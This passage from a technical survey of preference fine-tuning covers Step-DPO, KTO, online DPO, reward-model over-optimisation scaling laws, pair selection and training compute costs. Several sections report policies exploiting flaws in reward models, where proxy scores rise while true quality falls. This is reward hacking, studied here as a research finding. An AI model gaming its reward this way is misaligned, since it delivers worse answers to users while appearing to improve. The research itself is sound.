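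### Labelling single steps

Step-DPO applies the preference label to the step where a solution went wrong. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes each pair as a problem with some correct steps already written, plus a correct next step as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. In the clips problem, the shared steps would include the 24 clips for May, and the pair would compare adding with subtracting. Correct algebra after the mistake is no longer in the pair, so training can't penalise it.

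The extra work is finding the first wrong step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) surveys ways to do this. Step-DPO relies on a stronger language model to judge the steps. Other methods use tree search to explore several continuations from each step and estimate how promising each one is. They then pair a promising step with an unpromising one. For agents, CausalFlow changes individual steps to find which one caused the failure, then pairs that step with a corrected version.

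The reported gains are uneven. In *DIFFCOT*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Step-DPO and Full-Step-DPO, which scores every step, on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, Step-DPO changed accuracy by −0.9 to +4.8 points, and Full-Step-DPO raised it by 0.7 to 4.4 points. On medium-difficulty MATH problems, the gains were 1.0 to 2.9 points for Step-DPO and 1.8 to 6.0 points for Full-Step-DPO. Both methods were baselines for the researchers' own method. The comparison did not include plain DPO, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from labelling steps.

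Step-level labels may also matter less than whether the model being trained wrote the solutions. When Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with DPO on a public set of 10,000 step-level pairs, it averaged 44.2%, compared with 47.9% after DPO on whole solutions it had written itself. Other models had written the step-level pairs, which Oh and colleagues suggest explains part of the difference.

### Labelling solutions separately

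KTO computes a loss for each solution separately, so its loss on a correct solution rises if that solution becomes less likely. With the earlier log-ratios of −10 for the correct solution and −15 for the incorrect one, β = 0.1 and a reference point of 0, the gradient raising the correct solution's log-probability is about a third larger than the gradient lowering the incorrect one's, whereas in DPO the two are always equal in size.

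Yuan and colleagues compared the methods while developing Eurus, a family of open reasoning models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter SFT model on 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect attempts at mathematics, coding and logic problems, along with 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Before this training, the model averaged 46.5% over 12 tests. KTO raised the average to 48.8%, while DPO lowered it to 44.5%. DPO's largest drop was on LeetCode programming problems, where accuracy fell from 20.0% to 8.3%. At 70 billion parameters, DPO training failed because the implicit rewards kept falling without limit, whereas KTO raised the average from 57.1% to 58.4%.

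The implicit rewards of the chosen solutions fell below zero during DPO but rose during KTO. Yuan and colleagues conclude that raising these rewards is especially useful for reasoning. That is consistent with likelihood displacement, but the source of the data could also partly explain DPO's poor result. Other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the pairs, and DPO performs poorly when trained on answers unlike the policy's own.

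The *Bathys* experiment found the same order in a current search agent. The 9-billion-parameter agent answered 53.5% of questions correctly after SFT, 49.5% after DPO and 57.0% after KTO. The 27-billion-parameter agent scored 65.0%, 63.5% and 66.5%. The test had only 200 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and KTO's gain over SFT on the larger agent is three questions. DPO and KTO also used the data in different forms, as the researchers note, so the difference between their scores may not come from the loss function alone.

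KTO's advantage disappears in some other experiments. DPO beat KTO at 7 billion parameters in Li's GSM8K comparison, covered earlier, and on two of Oh and colleagues' three models. In both studies the models trained on their own solutions. KTO may be the safer choice mainly when other models wrote the data, as they did for Eurus and partly for Bathys, but nobody has tested this directly.

### Fresh pairs from the current policy

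Iterative and online DPO replace the pairs during training, which should also limit displacement. If probability moves to a new kind of wrong solution, the policy will soon generate examples of it, and these will appear as rejected answers in later pairs.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they renewed the pairs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on competition-style mathematics problems and used a program to check the final answers. One copy of the model wrote the solutions and another was trained on them. They updated the writing copy after every training step in online DPO, every 10 or 100 steps in what they call semi-online DPO, and never in offline DPO. The table gives accuracy in percent.

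| Method | MATH500 | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 |

Updating the solution-writing copy of the model every 100 steps was enough to get the full benefit. A team can therefore generate solutions for many steps in parallel, without waiting for each update. The differences among the last four rows are too small to rank the methods.

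Adding Pang and colleagues' likelihood term to the online and semi-online runs brought no benefit. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the chosen solutions hadn't become much less likely without it, so the term had little to correct. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert mentions displacement as a possible reason online methods outperform plain DPO, but says its exact effect in practice isn't well known.

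Training on fresh pairs sometimes diverged suddenly. The researchers reduced this problem by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that limits updates when gradients are tiny. When they kept the original reference model throughout, solutions were more likely to become suddenly very short, and accuracy fell. The policy's uncertainty about its next token also dropped sharply in all the online and semi-online runs on mathematics, and the researchers found no reliable way to prevent this. They tested only one starting model.

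### Why verifiable rewards took over

All the mathematics experiments above took their labels from the final answer or from a judgement of each step, and none needed human preferences. When a program can check a solution, the result is usually a better reward than a reward model's score, because the check costs almost nothing per solution and stays accurate when the policy starts writing solutions unlike any that annotators have judged. This makes over-optimisation much less of a danger. Oh and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the dominant way to train models to reason step by step.

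GRPO's loss function probably contributed less to this shift. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO did just as well as GRPO with the same checks, even though it used only one correct and one incorrect solution from each group while GRPO used them all. Pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one made no substantial difference. The gains seem to come from accurate rewards on newly generated solutions, which either loss can use. Neither method learns from a problem on which all the attempts succeed or all fail, and roughly half of the problems in each batch were of this kind in these experiments.

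Checking the final answer can still reward bad reasoning. A random guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time, so Lanchantin and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions. They also removed proofs, because a program that compares final answers can't check them. The remaining 261,440 problems cover only mathematics with final answers that a program can check, and success on them doesn't guarantee sound reasoning elsewhere.

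Online training also takes more time. Oh and colleagues' offline method reached 73% on MATH500 in about 3 hours on two H200 GPUs, including an hour to generate the solutions. DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, took about 17 hours to reach a similar score. A team can also reuse the offline solutions when testing other settings. The comparison used a 4-billion-parameter model, and the time saved could differ for larger models or longer runs.

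### What preference data still does for reasoning models

Users also ask reasoning models for explanations, advice and prose, which no program can check. Lanchantin and colleagues tested whether training on tasks with checkable answers carries over to tasks without them, and vice versa. They trained models with online DPO, using checked answers for mathematics and a reward model's scores for chat. A language model judged the chat answers on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

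| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Mathematics training alone improved chat only slightly, so a model that has to do both still needs preference training or something like it. Chat training alone made the model much worse at mathematics, and doing it last erased the entire gain from the mathematics stage. Training on both together, or finishing with mathematics, kept most of the gain. The reward model favoured long answers, so the researchers adjusted for length when choosing which checkpoints to evaluate, but some of the chat improvement may still reflect the reward model's biases.

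Some developers also use a preference stage to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, Olmo 3, an open model from November 2025, went through DPO on pairs of answers, one from a strong model and one from a weak model. Such pairs need no judge, because the developer assumes that the stronger model's answer is better. The two answers are also likely to differ more than two answers from the same model, which should reduce displacement if Razin and colleagues are right. But the policy wrote neither answer, so it loses some of the benefit of training on its own outputs.

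The Bathys agents were trained with SFT, then KTO, then reinforcement learning. For the larger agent, KTO added 1.5 points on the 200 questions and reinforcement learning added another 9. KTO made the agent check its own work more, but the agent also ran out of time more often, on 26.0% of questions compared with 15.5% after SFT. Reinforcement learning cut this to 4.5%. All the reinforcement learning runs the researchers compared started from the KTO model, so they don't show whether the final agent would have been worse without KTO.

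Preference pairs can also train a model to reason more briefly, which a program that checks only the answer does not reward. However, *ChainPrune* (2026) reports that both DPO and SimPO lowered reasoning accuracy when the chosen solution was the shorter one, and attributes this to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected solutions rising and falling together. Razin and colleagues noticed that pairs with a high CHES score, which are the most prone to displacement, often have a longer rejected answer, so a dataset built to reward brevity may contain many such pairs.

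## How much preference data is needed and when to stop

Optimising against a reward model eventually makes answers worse, because the policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. More preference data delays this decline, but each extra comparison helps less than the one before. A developer has to decide how many comparisons to buy and how far to optimise against them, and the second decision depends on the first.

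### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the one the reward model scores highest is returned. The policy needs no further training, but each returned answer takes n times as much generation. Researchers often use this method to study over-optimisation because they can easily vary n and calculate the KL divergence with a formula.

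To derive the formula, let u be the share of the policy's possible answers that a given answer outscores. For an ordinary answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, it has density n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density, which comes to

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives a divergence of 0 for n = 1, 0.64 for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound. The actual divergence is lower when the policy repeats itself. A policy that always writes the same answer has a divergence of zero for any n.

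### How true quality rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and checked the results with the gold model.

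The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. (For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so d is closer to an ordinary distance.) These formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast over-optimisation cancels the improvement. Both have different values for the two methods. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, and the gain there is 1.25. At d = 5 the gain is back to zero. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a = 1 and b = 0.4, this is a KL divergence of about 20, with a gain of 1.8. (These coefficients are invented to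 show the shapes of the curves.)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes.

Noise in the proxy explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it falls. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus random noise, and the noise varies as much as the gold score. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy would then score, on average, 1 point above average on the gold model. Selecting more strongly for a high proxy score would still raise the gold score. The gold score can fall only if the proxy is systematically wrong about answers unlike its training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout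 the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was nearly the same for all proxy sizes and b fell smoothly as size increased, so the gold score peaked later and at a higher value. More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though less regularly than larger proxies did. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over a dataset gave the same gold score as one, while four times as much new data gave a much better score.

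Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger one did not over-optimise sooner. It gained less because it started from a higher score.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one method doesn't suit the other. With PPO, the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same whether or not the researchers used a KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings. A penalty can still be worth using to keep training stable.

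The formula also gives a reason to collect labels in rounds. If a developer splits the same total distance d into k equal parts and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each part, the predicted gain rises by b × d × log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in the rounds sum to d. The prediction can't hold for large k, since the predicted gain grows without limit as k increases.

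The version published in 2023 adds that the method can only give a lower bound on over-optimisation. The proxy and gold models have similar architectures and probably share some mistakes, which the gold scores can't reveal. The gold model also represents annotators who never misjudge what they want.

### The same pattern in DPO

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC is a related method whose loss for a pair is zero once β times the margin reaches 1. For each method and size, they tried seven values of β and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset.

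For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When β was low, most runs performed best after only a quarter of one pass over the data. IPO was less prone to the problem, as expected from its fixed target margin. The 1-billion-parameter model did worst and started to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest model was the most resistant. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is in effect a larger proxy. Larger proxies helped in both studies, so this finding need not contradict Gao and colleagues' result on policy size.

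Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but don't show which formula is right. Correcting for length did not remove the fall, so the policies must also have been exploiting something other than length.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to the coverage problem described earlier, in which the DPO loss can't distinguish between policies that treat unjudged answers differently.

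Likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of the chosen summaries during training, was not a useful warning sign in these runs. Win rates improved at first as this probability fell, and declined only after it had fallen further. Training loss and accuracy on the preference pairs also had little relation to win rate among models of the same size.

*Olmo 3* tunes the number of preference pairs, because the best number differed between tasks and training on more than that lowered performance. It searches over dataset size and learning rate together, since both affect how far the policy moves, and uses the combination that did best on its development tests. In DPO, using fewer pairs can have the same effect as stopping earlier, so this result doesn't mean that the extra pairs were bad.

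### How data and optimisation limit each other

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√( min(log M, K) )

The gain depends on the smaller of log M and K. If K is smaller, further optimisation on the same data can still improve the policy. If log M is smaller, the data limit the gain and further optimisation can't help.

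The theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The first part of the proof shows that neither quantity can be exceeded, using a separate argument for each:

- **KL budget.** A policy that ignores the rewards gets the average reward. A standard inequality from information theory limits the gain of any policy within K of it to K/t + t × s²/2, for every positive t. The limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s × √(2K).
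- **Data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is just the average. The policy can't do better than pick the best of those 2M answers, and the expected maximum of 2M normal draws is at most about s × √(2 log 2M).

The second part shows that a policy can come close to these limits. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers gives a complete ranking and uses no more than M comparisons. For M = 10,000, this is 141 answers and 9,870 comparisons. The policy then draws a random group of up to e^K ranked answers and picks the best, which keeps it within the KL budget. For large M and K, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. With noisy labels, the policy can rank answers by the share of comparisons they win, and the errors become negligible as the number of answers grows.

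To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then used best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to find the highest gold score each proxy could reach. The square root of log M explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks with noise-free labels and about 95–96% with noisy ones. Reweighting the sampled answers by e^(score × constant), an idealised version of RLHF, gave similar results.

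The experiment is strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because plain log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The choice between the two formulas matters when a team extrapolates. The table sets every constant in the formula to one and compares the predicted gains with those at 10,000 comparisons. Its last column applies a stopping rule explained below.

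| Comparisons | Gain, if it grows as √log M | Gain, if it grows as log M | KL budget, if 10,000 comparisons support 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −13% | −25% | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | baseline | baseline | 6.0 |
| 69,000 | +10% | +21% | 7.3 |
| 100,000 | +12% | +25% | 7.5 |
| 1,000,000 | +22% | +50% | 9.0 |

Under the square-root law, increasing the gain by 10% requires multiplying log M by 1.1² = 1.21, so M must rise from 10,000 to 10,000^1.21, or about 69,000. At $1 per label, the additional comparisons would cost about $59,000. Increasing M from 10,000 to a million raises the gain by only 22%. The fitted curves include an added constant, so the percentages for a real model will differ.

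The experiment used 300 pairs for each prompt, so the number of prompts rose with the number of comparisons, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. It therefore can't show how to divide a budget between new prompts and more pairs per prompt. A later section covers the benefit of extra prompts. The fit held from 600 comparisons upwards, which suggests that the threshold of 2,000 in Gao and colleagues' study may not apply to newer models.

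### A rule for stopping

The formula implies that the KL budget K should grow in proportion to log M. If K is much smaller than log M, the developer has collected information that the policy doesn't use. If K is much larger, the extra movement can't bring real gains and gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model. In theory, quality levels off at this point because the policy makes the best possible use of its data, but in practice it falls because real reward models give some poor answers high scores.

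The rule gives only a proportion. To find the constant for its own model and training method, a team has to save checkpoints throughout one run, compare them using a judge that played no part in training, and note the KL divergence of the best one. If this is 6 with 10,000 comparisons, it should be near 7.5 with 100,000, because log M is 1.25 times as large. Ten times the data therefore justifies only a slightly larger divergence. A team can use the estimate to decide where to save more checkpoints, but should still use the evaluations to choose which one to keep.

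Nobody has tested the rule on a trained policy. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and they list policy training and human preferences as future work. PPO uses more KL, which should change the constant and might also change the proportion.

A team can use the same checkpoints to decide whether to buy more labels, by training reward models on a quarter, a half and all of its data and comparing the best policy from each. Under the square-root law, doubling from 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons adds 4%, and doubling again adds 3.7% but costs twice as much. If the last doubling brought no measurable improvement, the next one probably won't either, unless the team changes how it chooses the pairs.

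### Choosing which pairs to label

Preference fine-tuning apparently needs far fewer pairs if they are chosen well. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of offline RLHF with 200,000. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and simulated the annotators with a reward model that Google had built from the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices.

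The offline baseline was ordinary RLHF, with all the labels collected on the SFT model's answers. The new method updated the reward model and then the policy after each batch of 64 prompts, so the next pairs came from a slightly better policy. The online version without a reward model, described earlier as uncompetitive, still did somewhat better than offline RLHF.

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to the training signal for each answer. That signal is usually the estimated probability that the answer beats the other one, minus a half. If the better answer has a 70% chance of winning, the two signals are +0.2 and −0.2, and a nudge of 0.02 changes them to +0.22 and −0.18. Training then raises the better answer's probability slightly more strongly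 than it lowers the worse one's. This may help for the same reason as the likelihood term in reasoning tasks, by keeping probability from shifting to answers that nobody has judged. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint also avoided the collapse, but gave lower win rates.

To choose pairs, the researchers added 100 small networks to the reward model, each starting from different random weights. Together they increased its size by less than 5%. The networks make similar predictions where the labels so far have settled a question, and their predictions vary elsewhere. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 answers, giving 120 possible pairs, and the annotator received the pair for which the 100 predicted probabilities varied most.

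Choosing the pair with the highest variance is different from choosing the pair whose predicted chance of winning is closest to 50%. If all 100 networks give an answer a 50% chance of winning, the variance is zero, and a label would improve the reward model little. If half of them predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is high, and a label shows which half is closer to the truth. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

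The tenfold saving comes partly from online training and partly from choosing pairs, since online training with random pairs also clearly beat the offline baseline. The same simulator supplied the labels and judged the final answers, so a policy could score well by learning the simulator's quirks. The paper's larger claim, that a million online labels would match a billion offline ones (a 1,000-fold saving), is extrapolated from curves fitted to each method's results. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts.

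These results are compatible with Aouad and colleagues' law, which assumes that the developer chooses pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. That assumption holds for the offline baseline but not for the online method, where each choice of pair depends on earlier labels.

In a simple setting, choosing which pairs to compare can greatly reduce the number of labels needed for a given gain. Ranking 141 answers by comparing every pair takes 9,870 comparisons. Finding only the best answer takes 140 in a knockout tournament, where each winner goes on to meet another winner, if the labels contain no errors. But the expected reward of the best answer grows slowly with the number of answers in the tournament, so the gains still grow slowly as labels are added.

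Both studies simulated their annotators with a reward model, so neither shows how much would be saved with human annotators. A simulated annotator has one consistent set of preferences, apart from random noise, but people differ in taste, so a system that selects uncertain comparisons may keep choosing pairs on which they disagree.

### When choosing pairs doesn't help

The best way to choose pairs also depends on what the labels will be used to train. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer each prompt, used various rules to choose two of the answers, and had a language model judge them. They used each dataset for DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points.

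| How they chose each pair | Answers judged per prompt | DPO, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A large model's answer over a small one's | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Selecting the most uncertain comparison was worse than selecting at random for DPO and about as good for reward models. Selecting pairs with a large gap in quality worked well for both. With two rules of this kind, DPO did better on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than on 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the results of training on the full original dataset, probably because they benefit more from variety. Asghari and colleagues' success with uncertain pairs partly fits this pattern,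 since their labels trained a reward model rather than the policy directly.

Much of the improvement in DPO came from one chat benchmark, where choosing response pairs by their quality gap gained 28 points and choosing them at random gained 8. On school mathematics, the gains were 4.0 and 2.4 points. The method reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of responses generated, because 30 models must first answer every prompt.

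Choosing among answers may bring little benefit when they all come from the policy itself. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested online DPO on four models with up to 7 billion parameters. Its selection rule first picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. This rule had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The one clear benefit was with Gemma 2B, where some runs on random pairs collapsed and runs on selected pairs did not. The study tested only this rule, so a better measure of uncertainty might have helped more.

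In the same experiments, some policies were severely over-optimised. With a weak reward model as the judge, they won more than 90% of comparisons while their average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by over 10 points. Choosing pairs selectively did not reliably prevent this.

*Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DOTA, a system that tries to reduce the compute needed for data selection by choosing prompts before the policy has answered them. Most selection methods generate and score answers to every prompt and then discard many of the pairs, which saves training time but not generation time. They also tend to choose pairs by the gap in the reward model's scores, even if the policy has already learned to prefer the better answer.

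DOTA instead estimates how much a pair would change the current policy. Pairs that the policy has already learned have little effect on it, as the earlier table of DPO gradients showed. Calculating the effect exactly requires both the policy and the reference model, but Zhang and colleagues show that when the two stay close, the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers give a good approximation, which they call *preference perplexity*. In each round, DOTA uses this measure to find promising prompts and generates answers only for those. On three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced total computation to about a third without lowering average performance. A team paying human annotators would also save on labels if the selected prompts were equally informative with human labels, but the experiments used a reward model for labelling and did not test this.

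## What a training run costs and how to lower it

The compute cost of a training run depends on how much memory the models need, which sets the minimum number of GPUs, and on the number of arithmetic operations, which sets how long those GPUs must run. A developer can estimate both beforehand from the number of parameters. Real runs usually take several times longer than estimated because generation is slow and GPUs often wait for one another.

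### What has to fit in memory

In mixed-precision training, GPUs do most calculations with 16-bit numbers but apply the updates to a 32-bit copy of each parameter, because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number. For a model trained this way with Adam, *ZeRO* (2019) counts 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit parameter
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit copy
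- 4 bytes for Adam's running average of the gradient
- 4 bytes for its running average of the squared gradient

A frozen model needs only its 16-bit parameters, or 2 bytes each. PPO trains the policy and the critic and keeps the reward and reference models frozen, so it needs 16 + 16 + 2 + 2 = 36 bytes per parameter if all four models are the same size. DPO needs half as much. The last column of the table gives the number of 80 GB GPUs that a 70-billion-parameter model would fill.

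| Method | Bytes per parameter | 7B | 70B | GPUs filled at 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 16 | 112 GB | 1,120 GB | 14 |
| DPO | 18 | 126 GB | 1,260 GB | 16 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 20 | 140 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| PPO | 36 | 252 GB | 2,520 GB | 32 |

The reward model and critic can be much smaller than the policy. With a 70-billion-parameter policy and a reward model and critic of 7 billion parameters each, PPO needs about 1,390 GB of memory, slightly less than GRPO with a full-sized reward model.

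These figures exclude activations, the intermediate results that a network keeps for the backward pass. Activation memory grows with the number of tokens processed together, the number of layers and the width of each layer. Most developers reduce it with gradient checkpointing, which discards most activations and recalculates them when needed. This requires roughly one more forward pass.

Generation also needs extra memory, because the model stores two vectors per token in each layer to avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token. In a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which is typical at 70 billion parameters, this takes about 1.3 million numbers per token, or 2.6 GB for a 1,000-token answer. Many current models reduce this several-fold by sharing the vectors between parts of the attention mechanism, but generating hundreds of answers at once still takes a lot of memory.

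A real system therefore needs many more GPUs than the table suggests. *LlamaRL* (2025), from Meta, reports that PPO on the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes at least 512 H100 GPUs. Based on the figures above, the models alone would fill about 173 GPUs.

### How many operations a run takes

A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because it calculates gradients for both the parameters and the inputs of each layer (*CWM*, 2025). Together, the two passes take about 6 operations per parameter per token, the figure that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) also uses.

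The table adds up these operations for each method, again with models of equal size.

| Step | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy generates the answer | 2 | 2 | none |
| Reward model scores it | 2 | 2 | none |
| Reference model scores it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Critic makes its predictions | 2 | none | none |
| Policy trains | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Critic trains | 6 | none | none |
| Operations per parameter per token | 20 | 12 | 8 |

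The PPO figure is for one update per answer. Developers often make several, and each extra update adds 12 operations, so four updates bring the total to 56.

The count also ignores the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. According to *CWM*, this part adds 6 × length × width × layers operations per token in training. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, it adds less than 1% at 1,000 tokens and 30% at 32,000. It doubles the total at about 107,000 tokens, so it matters for long-running agents but hardly for ordinary chat.

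### A worked example at 70 billion parameters

Suppose a developer has 300,000 preference pairs with 1,000-token answers and GPUs that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of an H100's rated maximum. DPO processes both answers in each pair, or 600 million tokens in total. At 8 operations per parameter per token, training a 70-billion-parameter model takes 3.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 233 GPU-hours. On 64 GPUs, the run would take under four hours.

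PPO with four answers to each of 300,000 prompts processes 1.2 billion tokens at 20 operations per parameter, which takes about 1,170 GPU-hours. This is five times as much as DPO, because PPO does 2.5 times as much work per token and processes twice as many answers. Training a 70-billion-parameter reward model on the pairs would take another 175 GPU-hours. These figures exclude the prompts, which could increase the totals by up to half if each had 500 tokens. In DPO, the policy normally processes the prompt twice, once with each answer, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out.

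At $2 per GPU-hour, the price *Olmo 3* assumes, DPO costs about $470 and PPO about $2,300. Human labels for the 300,000 pairs would cost $300,000 at $1 each, over a hundred times as much as the PPO run. Labels from an AI judge would cost under $3,000, about the same as the PPO run.

Compute makes up more of the total cost when the developer has to repeat the run many times. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs. At 100 times, PPO would cost about $233,000, close to the price of the human labels. For a team with an established recipe, though, saving compute matters much less than buying the right labels.

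### Why real runs take longer

A model can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once, but it must write a new answer one token at a time. To write each token, the GPUs have to read every parameter from memory. If a 70-billion-parameter model is spread over eight H100s, each GPU reads 17.5 GB per token, which takes about 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token would take about 0.04 milliseconds, so a system writing only one answer leaves the GPUs waiting for memory over 99% of the time. When the system writes many answers at once, each read of the parameters produces a token for every answer. However, the vectors stored for those answers take up memory, which limits how many can run together.

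This can make generation the slowest part of PPO, although it accounts for only 2 of the 20 operations. In *trlX*, a paper on an open-source RLHF library, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) report that generation can take up to ten times as long as a combined forward and backward pass. If generation took ten times as long as the policy's training pass in the worked example, PPO would need about 4,550 GPU-hours instead of 1,170. DPO on a fixed dataset requires no generation during training, but somebody still had to generate the answers in the dataset.

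Many GPUs are also underused while the longest answers finish. If most answers end by token 1,000 but one continues to token 4,000, three-quarters of the generation time goes to a few long answers. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can score finished answers while the policy is still writing the longer ones. This takes more memory, and the policy must still generate each answer's tokens in order, however much parallel hardware is available.

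When separate GPUs handle generation and training, the system also has to copy the updated policy from one group to the other. *LlamaRL* cites a transfer time of 112 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model in OpenRLHF, another training system. Meta's system took 1.2 seconds by copying directly between the GPUs' memories. A whole training step at this size took 21 seconds on Meta's system, so the slower transfer would have taken up most of the run.

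### How the estimates compare with reported runs

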